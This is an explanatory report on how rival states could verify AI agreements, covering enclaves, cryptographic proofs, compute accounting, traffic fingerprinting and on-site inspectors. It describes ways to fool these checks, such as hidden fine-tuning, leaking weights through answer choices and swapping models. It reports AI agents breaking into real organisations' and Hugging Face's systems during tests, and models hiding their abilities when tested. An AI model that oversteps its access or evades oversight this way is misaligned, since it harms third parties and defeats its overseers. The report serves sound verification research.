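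Using several suppliers could also reduce the risk. The verifier could replay the same training steps on chips from two suppliers, with a tolerance for rounding, and a false result would then pass only if both suppliers' chips were compromised in compatible ways. But the suppliers may not be independent, and two brands of chip from the same factory offer less protection than two made separately. O'Gara and colleagues note that a few companies dominate the supply chain, with NVIDIA designing the chips and TSMC making them, and that most of these companies are in countries allied with the United States.

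### Whose chips, and whose certificate keys?

If an American developer used NVIDIA chips to prove to China that it filtered its data, China would have to accept a root certificate that belongs to an American company. If the US government ordered NVIDIA to certify a key for a chip that didn't exist, software holding that key could sign any report, and the report would pass all six steps. China would also have to rely on NVIDIA's list of cancelled certificates. If China's own developers used NVIDIA chips, the United States could have those chips' certificates cancelled and make an honest developer appear to be cheating.

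The United States would have fewer doubts about the certificates if a Chinese developer used NVIDIA chips, but China would physically control the chips. If the developer used Chinese chips, the United States would have to worry about both the certificates and the physical control. No existing brand of chip solves the problem for both states.

The two states could create a joint root certificate, with its secret key split so that neither could sign anything alone. Officials from both would attend when each chip received its identity key, to make sure nobody kept a copy. Petrie and colleagues describe something similar for software updates, which would need signatures from a group of states. But a joint certificate for 100,000 chips would require joint supervision of a factory, and neither government has shown any sign of wanting that.

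Each state could instead supply its own small recording device for every server, and both devices would have to sign each record. The devices would need to compute the hashes from the traffic they observed, because signing hashes supplied by the developer would prove nothing. To guard against spying, the host would need to examine the design and read every message from the devices before it left the building. This is close to the network taps in the plan by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, but nobody has built taps that are fast enough.

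A small, jointly guarded computing cluster seems the most practical choice for now. Ansari describes an earlier proposal of this kind, in which the two parties run the checks on a neutral cluster they have agreed on. The developer would train on its own chips and keep a transcript, and the cluster would replay a random sample of the steps. Replaying 1 per cent of a 100,000-chip run as it happened would require roughly 1,000 similar chips, or about 14 racks. The cluster would hold the developer's data and weights during the checks, so it could have no outside connection, and both states would have to supervise the erasure of its memory afterwards.

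With so few chips, the states could choose them at random from ordinary commercial stock, so the maker would not know which ones to tamper with. They could also buy from two makers and take some chips apart. Guards from both states would be in the building, so the result would not have to depend on NVIDIA's certificate. The cluster could instead sign the result with a key the two states had created together in the same room.

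## How can a developer prove that the agreed tests were run on the model it releases?

A developer can load the model onto a protected machine that runs the tests and signs a record linking the scores to a hash of the weights. If the developer then releases weights with the same hash, the verifier knows that the scores came from the released model. Google has tested a commercial model on such a machine, using questions that outside evaluators kept secret from Google. Two rival states using this method would have to guard the machine together. The record would also not show whether the tests were good.

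The testing clause is the easiest of the three to verify, partly because testing takes much less computation than training. The draft clause allows 400 tasks, ten attempts per task and 200,000 tokens per attempt, or at most 800 million tokens. Pretraining on 10 trillion tokens would involve 12,500 times as many, and each would take about three times as much arithmetic because of the backward pass. The weights also stay the same throughout the tests, so one hash identifies them, whereas a training record needs a new hash after every step. The verifier also doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model.

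### What the record has to tie together

| Part of the record | What the developer could do if the record left it out |
|---|---|
| Weights | Test a weaker model |
| Test items | Replace hard tasks with easy ones |
| Prompts, tools and settings | Allow two attempts instead of ten |
| Scoring code | Count correct solutions as failures |
| All results | Run the suite several times and report the lowest score |
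| Released model | Test one model and release another |

The protected machine can cover the first five with one signature:

record = Sign(k; H(weights), H(items), H(set-up), H(scorer), H(transcripts), score, n)

Here k is the machine's signing key, and n is a fresh random number from the verifier. The verifier issues one number for each permitted run and counts a run as failed if the developer never returns a record for it, so the developer can't hide bad results. The last row of the table needs a separate check at release.

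### Attestable Audits

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, listed verifiable audits among the field's unsolved problems. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that uses enclaves, another name for trusted execution environments. It has three stages:

1. The developer may first send its encrypted model to an enclave that compresses it, storing each weight with fewer bits. The enclave signs a statement that links the hashes of the full and compressed versions.
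2. For the audit, a fresh enclave starts from public software and creates an encryption key. The developer and the auditor check its attestation, then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted tests. It runs the tests and signs a record that ties the overall result to the hashes of the model, the test items and the test code. The record goes into a public log.
3. To serve customers, the developer loads the model into another enclave, which shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the log. Otherwise it signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result.

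The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the test items or code. The auditor and a regulator agree on the tests beforehand. In an agreement between states, a few jointly approved specialists would have to take the regulator's place, since the developer can't itself check that the tests are fair.

The prototype ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight, in an enclave on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, while the uncompressed model on an AI chip without an enclave produced 202. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 on the AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues quote a figure of 21.7 times, but this compares the AI chip with ordinary processors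 without an enclave, and the enclave roughly doubles the cost again.

At the prototype's rates, the 800 million tokens in the draft clause would cost about $46,000 and take one machine nearly 14 years, although many machines could share the work. Most of the overhead comes from using ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on AI chips could cut it to about five times the normal cost. That estimate may be too high, since Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of only 1 to 3 per cent when running finished models on protected B200 chips.

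Compression is a more serious problem for an agreement. The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed one. Under the draft clause, a low score permits release, so a developer would gain by testing a compressed copy and releasing the original. The agreement should therefore require tests on the weights in the exact format the developer will release.

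The prototype also depends on Amazon, which designed the enclave and runs the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on enclaves from several makers, so that each party can choose which result to believe. Repeating the audit makes a score harder to fake, but it also makes the secrets easier to steal, because a thief needs to break into only one of the enclaves. If two makers' enclaves each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being compromised, there would be a 1 per cent chance that both were compromised and a 19 per cent chance that at least one was.

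### Why evaluators need secrecy too

Even an honest developer may train on test items by accident if records of the tests end up in its training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. An evaluator normally sends its questions to the developer's servers in readable form, and has to trust any promise the developer makes not to keep them.

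Governments have further reasons to keep test questions secret. A set of questions about weapons could show a rival what a government's own scientists know. Secret questions can also be reused, which makes the scores of successive models easier to compare.

Trask and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave with one H100 chip. The test questions came from an unused part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI systems, encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and judged them. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private questions.

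In the full design, both sides must approve all the code before anything runs. Either side may hide parts that contain trade secrets. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and none that could send data out of the enclave.

The pilot fell short of this. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, and a Google service signed the attestation. Google was therefore the developer, the cloud operator and the signer. AVERI accepted this arrangement, but a rival government would not.

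Trask and colleagues put the overhead below 5 per cent, but they took this figure from an NVIDIA article and did not measure it in the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing costs. Agreements and code review would probably take much longer between rival states.

The agreement also has to limit what leaves the enclave. A count of solved tasks between 0 and 400 carries less than 9 bits, far too little to smuggle out a model. Full transcripts could contain stolen weights or reveal the test items. The enclave could encrypt the transcripts so that reading them requires a key from each side, and the two sides would use their keys only in a dispute.

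### Proving a score with cryptography

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) replaces the enclave with zero-knowledge proofs. For each test question, the developer proves that a model with a given hash produced the answer. The developer can publish all these proofs together, which also reveals the answers, or make one further proof that shows only the final score. The weights stay secret, but the proofs reveal the general type of model.

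These proofs are very slow to produce for language models, because each token needs its own proof. For a toy model with 250,000 weights, each proof took 2,781 seconds to produce and required a 219-gigabyte file. Even for this toy model, proofs for the 800 million tokens in the draft clause would take about 70,000 years on one machine. Checking each proof took under three seconds.

Specialised systems such as zkLLM do better. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) found that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a Llama model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, proving the answers to 500 multiple-choice questions would take about 54 hours, if each answer needs only one run. That would be practical for a short multiple-choice test, but not for tasks in which a model writes thousands of tokens.

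Anchuri and colleagues also propose a much cheaper method that checks only a small part of each calculation. A language model computes in layers, and each number in a layer depends on numbers in the layer before:

a(j) = φ(Σ w(i,j) · a(i))

Here a(j) is the number being computed, the a(i) are the numbers that feed into it, the w(i,j) are weights, and φ is a fixed function. The developer commits to all these numbers. The verifier picks one number in the output at random, and the developer reveals it along with the weights and earlier numbers that produced it. The verifier recomputes the number, then picks one of the earlier numbers and repeats the check, working back to the original question. Checking isolated numbers worked less well, because different models often compute similar values in their early layers.

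| Method | Model | Cost | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on ordinary processors (Schnabl and colleagues) | 8 billion weights, compressed | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens | Score and hashes |
| Zero-knowledge proof (South and colleagues) | 250,000 weights | 2,781 seconds per token | Answers, or only the score |
| zkLLM, as measured by Anchuri and colleagues | 7 billion weights | 388 seconds per run | Answer |
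| Random path check (Anchuri and colleagues) | 7 billion weights | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, 12.4 to verify | Answer, some weights and intermediate numbers |

The path check is fast, but its formal guarantee applies only when a developer substitutes a model that behaves substantially differently, so it would not cover a model that behaves normally except when it sees a secret trigger phrase. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge the intermediate numbers of the Llama model, and none of the roughly 3.5 million paths they examined came close to passing. An intelligence agency might find better methods than the ones they tried. Every check also reveals some of the weights, so a rival that asked for enough checks could collect much of the model.

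For two states, the best option is probably to run the tests in an enclave on the small, jointly guarded cluster that could also replay training steps. The guards would make the hardware much harder to tamper with, and the tests are short enough to run on a cluster that small.

### Certifying a rival's tests

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI report, considers how two governments could evaluate each other's models. It proposes running only code that both governments have approved, in a trusted execution environment where neither can see the other's sensitive data. The code and weights would have to match those used in training or deployment. MIRI's *Summary*, published in 2026, explains that this check could expose an attempt to substitute a weaker model during the test.

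Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Even if the security problems are solved, they expect many important properties of AI systems to remain hard to verify because the science of evaluation is at an early stage. They argue that current evaluations can't assess what a model is inclined to do, as opposed to what it can do. The draft testing clause avoids this difficulty because it covers only tests of abilities, but the results of those tests provide little evidence about whether the safety training worked.

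### What an attested score leaves out

An enclave can keep test tasks from leaking during the test, but they may have leaked earlier. A developer that obtained the draft clause's tasks could train its model to fail them, because a low score permits release. If the developer has committed to its training data, an inspector can search the data for the tasks. The verifier could also add newly written tasks of similar difficulty. If the model solved 10 per cent of the old tasks and 25 per cent of the new ones, the developer would need to explain the difference.

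The record also can't show that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. According to Scher and Thiergart, effective evaluation may require repeated experiments and further training of the model, with direct access to the weights. This is awkward in an enclave because every new idea requires another round of code review. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two sides might build an "evaluations bot", an AI system that both trust to experiment on the model and report only the result. No such system exists, and both sides would need to be sure that it was competent and could not be manipulated. For now, the verifier's experts could spend several weeks with the model in a secure room, using the practice tasks, before both sides settle the code for the final run. Even then, a model that detects it is being tested may hide its abilities.

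The test environment may also differ from its description. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that supplied the environment. In three incidents, they broke into the systems of real organisations while trying to complete the exercise.

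Neither company had known about the error. The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic found them in July, and only because a similar incident at OpenAI had prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a fourth incident, from January, went undiscovered until August. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

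A signed record of those tests could have been genuine and still misleading. It would have included a matching hash of the prompt, which described an isolated simulation, but a matching hash doesn't show that the simulation was isolated. An enclave's attestation covers the software inside it, but a cybersecurity test may involve a network of other machines. Internet access can also change the score, since a model might look up a solution or waste its attempts on the wrong target.

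Inspectors who read a random sample of transcripts would probably have missed the break-ins. The three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs, so a sample of 3,000 would have had about a 12 per cent chance of including one. Testing the environment directly would be better. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In an agreement between states, inspectors could try to reach an outside server from each machine before the run, and keep their own log of network traffic until the run ends.

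### From the tested weights to the released model

If the developer publishes its weights, anyone can download the file, compute the hash and compare it with the one in the test record. Most leading models run on the developer's own servers, where customers never see the file. For those, the two states could agree on the following steps:

1. Before the tests, the developer commits to the weights in the format it will serve.
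2. The protected machine checks the weights against this commitment, runs the tests and signs the record.
3. Both sides add the record to a public log.
4. At release, each server loads the weights into an enclave, computes their hash, and starts serving customers only if the hash is in the log.
5. The enclave signs its answers, so that a customer can check which weights produced them.

Hashing is fast enough for this. A 2-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes to hash at 2 gigabytes per second, and a server has to do it only when it starts. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that reuses the start-up hash for every answer and signs answers in batches to save time. The hash has to cover the serving software and standing instructions as well as the weights, because changing any of them can change how the model behaves. An updated model has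 a new hash, so the developer would have to test it before the servers accepted it.

Without enclaves on every server, the verifier can make spot checks. South and colleagues describe a "predict, then prove" approach, in which the developer answers customers immediately and proves an answer later if somebody challenges it. For a large model, the jointly guarded cluster could instead rerun the challenged request on the tested weights and check that the original answer was a likely one. The verifier should send its requests through ordinary customer accounts, so that the developer can't recognise them. If the developer used a different model for 1 per cent of requests, and the check always exposed the substitution, 300 random challenges would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. This works only if the substitutions are spread over all customers, and a developer could still give an untested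 version to customers the verifier can't impersonate, such as its own country's armed forces.

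## How could a verifier rule out training that was never declared?

With equipment that nobody has built yet, a verifier could rule out a large undeclared training run in a data centre it knew about. A short run would be much harder to rule out. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, an accounting error of 1 per cent leaves enough computing time each month to fine-tune a leading model hundreds of times. A short run may be enough to undo safety training, so a promise about safety training is harder to verify than a limit on pretraining.

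### Why a complete record is not enough

Suppose the developer in the invented agreement filters its data, carries out the safety training, runs the tests and hands over a flawless transcript. It then copies the weights and trains the copy to help with cyberattacks. Everything in the transcript is still true, and the released model still has the right hash. But the developer now has a second model, which it can use itself or give to its government.

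Undeclared training might need little data to undermine a model's refusals, since Souly and colleagues did so with few poisoned examples. But they mixed the examples into safety training instead of adding a separate run, so this is only indirect evidence.

Signed records and replays cover only the steps in the transcript. To prove that there were no other steps, the developer has to account for every chip that could have run them. Similarly, a receipt proves that a shop made a sale, but to show that there were no unrecorded sales, the owner has to compare all the receipts with the remaining stock.

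### Compute accounting

Compute accounting applies the same idea to chips. The developer declares every chip it has and everything the chips did, and the verifier checks whether the declared work fills the available time:

U = N · t − D

Here N is the number of chips, t is the length of the period, D is the chip time that the declared work needed, and U is the chip time left unexplained. The verifier also has to replay samples of the declared work, because the developer could declare jobs it never ran to account for the unexplained time.

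D is hard to measure. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest calculating it from the number of operations in the declared work:

D = operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, and ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent. If a developer claims 40 per cent but achieves 50, it finishes the work in four-fifths of the declared time and has a fifth of its capacity free. To keep the error to 1 per cent, the verifier would have to distinguish 40 per cent from 40.4. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day alone.

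The verifier could assume that the developer worked as efficiently as anyone can in practice, and treat slower work as suspicious. Honest developers with inefficient software would then have unexplained time, so Baker and colleagues suggest helping them speed up. The verifier could also estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use, or check whether the pattern of that use fits the declared job. All three methods still have unsolved technical problems.

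### Shavit's proposal

Much of this work goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind announced in 2022. The proposal has four parts:

1. At random times, about once every ten days, each chip's firmware saves a hash of the model weights in its memory. If the times were predictable, the developer could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
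2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run and has to match each saved hash to one of them. The verifier tests the transcripts with methods such as replay.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, read their logs and look for signs of tampering.
4. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that a developer can't build up a secret stock.

A saved hash that matches no valid transcript is evidence of undeclared training. Larger runs take fewer inspections to catch. Training Chinchilla would take a single H100 chip about 6,670 days at full speed. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run that size within a month, inspectors would need to examine about 13,300 chips a year from a stock of 100,000. For a run 220 times as large, 60 chips a year would be enough. The guarantee covers only runs that go on to at least twice the chosen size, because the developer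 could have stopped at the limit.

Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could watch for training runs of 10^25 operations among 10 million chips worldwide. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021. But some chips would have to be exempt, because firmware can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. The proposal also leaves out small training runs and the fine-tuning of existing models, though Shavit acknowledges that these can cause substantial harm.

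### How much training fits into 1 per cent?

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 H100 chips, which gives it 3 million chip-days in a 30-day month. If the accounting of chip use is accurate to within 1 per cent, 30,000 chip-days could go unexplained, enough to run 1,000 chips in secret all month.

Now suppose the developer wants to fine-tune a model with a trillion weights on 200,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each, or 400 million tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, so the job needs

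6 × 10^12 × (4 × 10^8) = 2.4 × 10^21 operations

At half speed, a chip does about 4.3 × 10^19 operations a day, so the job takes about 56 chip-days. About 540 such jobs would fit in the unexplained time. The table compares this job with larger ones, using Shavit's figures for Chinchilla and for PaLM, a larger Google model from 2022.

| Undeclared job | Chip-days at half speed | Share of the cluster's month | Time on 1,000 hidden chips |
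|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a trillion-weight model on 400 million tokens | 56 | 0.002% | 80 minutes |
| Training Chinchilla | 13,300 | 0.4% | 13 days |
| Training PaLM | 59,200 | 2% | 2 months |
| Pretraining a trillion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens | 1.4 million | 46% | Nearly 4 years |

Accounting with a 1 per cent error would therefore be enough to enforce a limit on large pretraining runs. But to rule out a single fine-tuning job, the verifier would have to know what every chip was doing to within about 1.6 seconds a day.

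Shavit's random snapshots have a similar weakness. The fine-tuning job would leave about six snapshots in the whole cluster. Inspectors who examined 1,100 chips a month, the rate needed to detect Chinchilla's training run, would have about a 6 per cent chance of finding one. For a 90 per cent chance, they would have to examine about 41,000 chips every month.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide undeclared computing into secret work in known data centres and work in secret data centres. They describe six layers of verification, each meant to deal with both.

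| Layer | How it could expose undeclared training | Ready to use? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign a certificate for every job and keep a count, so the developer can't delete one | No, current features are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips, and the verifier compares it with the declared work | No, nobody has solved how to analyse the samples |
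| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices provide the readings for compute accounting | No, the sensors and the analysis need more research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report secret runs or sites | Mostly, but their effectiveness is unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Verifiers look for inconsistencies in what people tell them | Mostly, but people may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | States already do this, but its effectiveness is unclear |

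For secret data centres, the three technical layers rely on tracking chips from the factory, or on chips and servers that run only if they comply with the rules. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around all three until research on them progresses substantially. If the built-in security features have flaws that cannot be repaired, states might have to replace millions of chips.

The layers that rely on people work best against large projects. OpenAI's published list of contributors to GPT-4 has 287 names, and Google's list for Gemini has 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one would do so. If only five people knew about a secret fine-tuning job, that chance would be 5 per cent.

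Baker and colleagues limit their claims to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They suggest that chip features and network taps might also cover small-scale use of a leading model, but they doubt that sensors or staff reports would. The same reasoning should apply to short training runs, so the layers that states could use soonest are poorly suited to catching the run in the example.

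### Looking for secret data centres

A developer could also do the training at a site the verifier doesn't know about. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways governments can look for such sites without the other state's permission: studying satellite and infrared images, encouraging whistleblowers, monitoring electricity use, and searching customs and financial records. Large data centres use a lot of power and give off heat that is difficult to hide.

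Three more methods require on-site access. Inspectors could visit data centres to compare chips with the declared list, and visit AI developers to examine code and training records. At chip factories, they could use the floor space and the number of chip-printing machines to estimate the largest possible output. This estimate is especially useful for compute accounting because it lets the verifier check the total number of chips without relying on the developer's word.

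Such access has precedents. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons can inspect at short notice. Inspectors stationed permanently at a site could watch more closely.

Wasil and colleagues warn that rough energy measurements may reveal only large violations, and that remote methods are weak at detecting violations in software. In the example, 250 chips could finish the fine-tuning in just over five hours. A room housing that many chips is unlikely to stand out in satellite images or national electricity data.

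### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Even if a verifier can't detect a short run, it may be able to stop the developer from taking the resulting model out of the data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published a design for this in June 2026. A device on every connection to the outside world would do the following:

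1. It replaces the adjustable parts of each packet's address label with random values that both sides help to generate, and sends packets out on a fixed schedule. This makes it harder to hide messages in the labels or the timing.
2. It hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. The developer stores the contents. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to send the matching data to a secure facility.
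4. The facility repeats the declared work and checks that it gives the same output.

The two sides wouldn't need a processor that they both trust, which avoids the main problem with attestation by the AI chips. Each side would supply some of the parts and check the other's with optical splitters, simple components that divide a beam of light into two copies. The developer could confirm that the verifier received only hashes, and the verifier could confirm that nobody had altered them.

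So far, Cankaya and colleagues have built only a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. They point out that existing equipment already does each part of the job at high speed, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, their highest estimate for storage is 1,260 petabytes a year, or about €22.5 million in hard drives.

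The design assumes that data can leave only through the monitored connections, so somebody also has to guard the building against hidden cables, radio transmitters and people carrying drives. It doesn't cover data centres the verifier doesn't know about, or limit what the developer could hide in incoming data, such as customers' requests.

The biggest weakness is that a developer could hide information in the model's answers. A model often has several reasonable choices for the next word, and rounding differences prevent the facility from always reproducing the exact choice, which leaves room to encode information in it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. They cite recent progress towards software that gives identical answers every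 time, which would largely close this gap.

If researchers can close the gap, this approach could work better against short training runs than compute accounting. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes whether its last training run took 80 minutes or three months. However, the changes from fine-tuning can take up far less space than the whole model. The developer could also keep the altered model inside and send out only short results, such as the answer to a military research question.

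### What a safety-training clause could promise

A developer would have to hide a large amount of computing to evade a limit on pretraining. But a training run of 80 minutes would break the draft safety-training clause, under which the developer "shall not change the weights afterwards". The data clause has the same problem if it requires that the model learned only from the filtered data. Baker and colleagues say their methods could check a rule about 90 per cent of a model's training data, but not necessarily one about 100 per cent, because a small amount of computing could break the stricter rule.

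The parties could make the safety-training clause easier to verify by applying it only to the weights the developer releases. An altered copy would then fail the hash check that servers make at release. To make secret copies less likely, the developer could also keep the weights encrypted so that only monitored chips could read them. Baker and colleagues mention this option, but it depends on chip security that does not exist yet.

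None of this helps once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone with enough chips can then fine-tune a copy. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the narrower clause could assure a rival state that ordinary customers were using the version with the agreed safety training, but not that the developer's own government was using it too.

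## What can people stationed inside an AI laboratory witness?

People on site can confirm that certain events happened, such as the hashing of a data file or the start of a test. They can also question staff, guard hardware and choose the samples for a replay. They can't see what thousands of chips are computing. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but OpenAI's published terms give evaluators much less freedom than inspectors have at American nuclear plants.

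### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has kept resident inspectors at power plants since 1978. It usually assigns at least two to each site. Federal rules require the plant to give them the same access as regular employees, without delay, and forbid plant staff to announce that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors walk through the plant, watch tests of safety equipment and read maintenance records. They can't operate anything, and an order to shut down has to come from the NRC. The NRC normally moves inspectors after seven years at most, to stop them growing too close to the people they check.

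Protecting secrets causes little trouble because the inspectors work for the plant's own government. The owner can also mark documents as trade secrets and ask the NRC to keep them out of its public files.

Most of the problems that resident inspectors report are minor, and inspectors can miss serious ones. In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the high-pressure water. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors were at the plant. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known of some signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognised how serious they were. More access would probably not have helped. An inspector at an AI company could similarly read a log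 entry about a changed grader without knowing that it mattered.

### Monitors at missile factories

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It also let each state watch one of the other's factories around the clock for up to 13 years. From July 1988, up to 30 American monitors lived beside a missile assembly plant at Votkinsk, Russia, and up to 30 Soviet monitors lived beside a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah.

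Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and continued to assemble the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Their first stages looked much alike, and an SS-20 could have left the factory inside an SS-25's canister. The monitors worked at the factory's gate and patrolled its fence, but had no right to enter. When a vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile came out, they could measure it and check its load. Up to eight times a year they could have a canister opened, and from 1990 they also had an X-ray machine.

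These limits protected Soviet secrets. The X-ray covered only the part of the missile that the Americans needed to see to tell the two types apart. Monitors needed permission to travel and could go no further than 50 kilometres from the site. Even so, in March 1990, during a dispute over how to operate the X-ray machine, the Soviets moved missiles out of the plant before the Americans had scanned them. The two governments settled the matter, and the monitoring continued until 2001, ten years after the Soviet Union dissolved. Neither side reported a banned missile leaving the other's plant.

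The gate was a good place to look for SS-20 missiles because each was more than 16 metres long and had to leave by road or rail. Monitors at the gate of a data centre could count the chips delivered, but they couldn't rely on seeing a model leave, because a model with a trillion weights fits on a pocket-sized drive.

### What a witness could do during the agreed procedure

Inspectors at an AI developer would have to be inside the building, at least at certain moments. Suppose that two of them arrive on the day pretraining begins. They could do the following:

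1. An engineer runs the agreed hashing program on the filtered data. The inspectors copy down the result, and both sides sign and date it.
2. The developer commits to a secret number, a. The inspectors roll dice to get a second number, b, and announce it. The developer then reveals a, and everyone computes the seed as the hash H(a, b).
3. The engineer loads the data, the seed and the approved training program. The inspectors pick ten servers at random from the floor plan, check their seals and compare their serial numbers with the declared list.
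4. During the run, the inspectors return without notice and choose a server. They compare the log of its work with readings from its power meter.
5. The inspectors roll dice to choose some of the saved weights for replay. They watch an engineer copy the files to a drive, seal it and take it to the jointly guarded cluster.

The dice prevent either side from choosing a convenient seed. The developer fixes a before it hears b, and the inspectors choose b before they see a. The dice also stop the developer from predicting which samples the inspectors will take.

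Each observation supports a narrow claim. In the first step, the inspectors learn that a file with a certain hash existed that morning, but not that the developer trained on it. The developer also controls the screen, which could display a hash that nobody computed. A better arrangement would let the inspectors compute the hash on a machine they had examined beforehand.

Inspectors can report physical evidence that software on the developer's machines can't provide, such as a broken seal or an unlisted cable. They would learn almost nothing from looking at the weights, because the numbers are unlabeled and reading a trillion of them at one per second would take about 31,700 years.

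### How many people would it take?

Staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. Thirty monitors, the limit at Votkinsk, could staff six posts. That would be enough for the entrances, the control room and the test room of one data centre, but a developer with five large sites might need 150 people.

Automated work is harder to watch. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 AI agents running at once on one platform. If each agent produced one transcript an hour, there would be 720,000 a day. If an inspector needed ten minutes to read each one, ten inspectors could read 480 a day, or 9,600 in a month of 20 working days. If one transcript in 1,000 showed a violation, they would almost certainly find one within the month. If only one in 100,000 did, they would have about a 9 per cent chance. As with replay, the inspectors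 would be much better at finding a common practice than a rare event.

Interviews can help inspectors decide what to examine. An engineer may know that somebody replaced a filter halfway through a run, or that a grader had a fault that isn't in the log. Inspectors can also question several engineers separately and look into whatever their accounts disagree about. This works only if the inspectors choose whom to question and the staff have no reason to fear the consequences of answering.

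### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. A report based on only the first two days would have relied on an incomplete record.

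Even then, the team had far too much to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it rated as significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' work often left out key details, was wrong or overconfident, or was very hard to understand.

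The investigators depended on OpenAI for goodwill as well as data. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments, but that apart from OpenAI's redactions they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that, while drafting and redacting the report, they had weighed the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. A resident inspector with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about losing future invitations.

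### The embedded evaluators of 2026

Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) gives the example of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with a model called Astra, but SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

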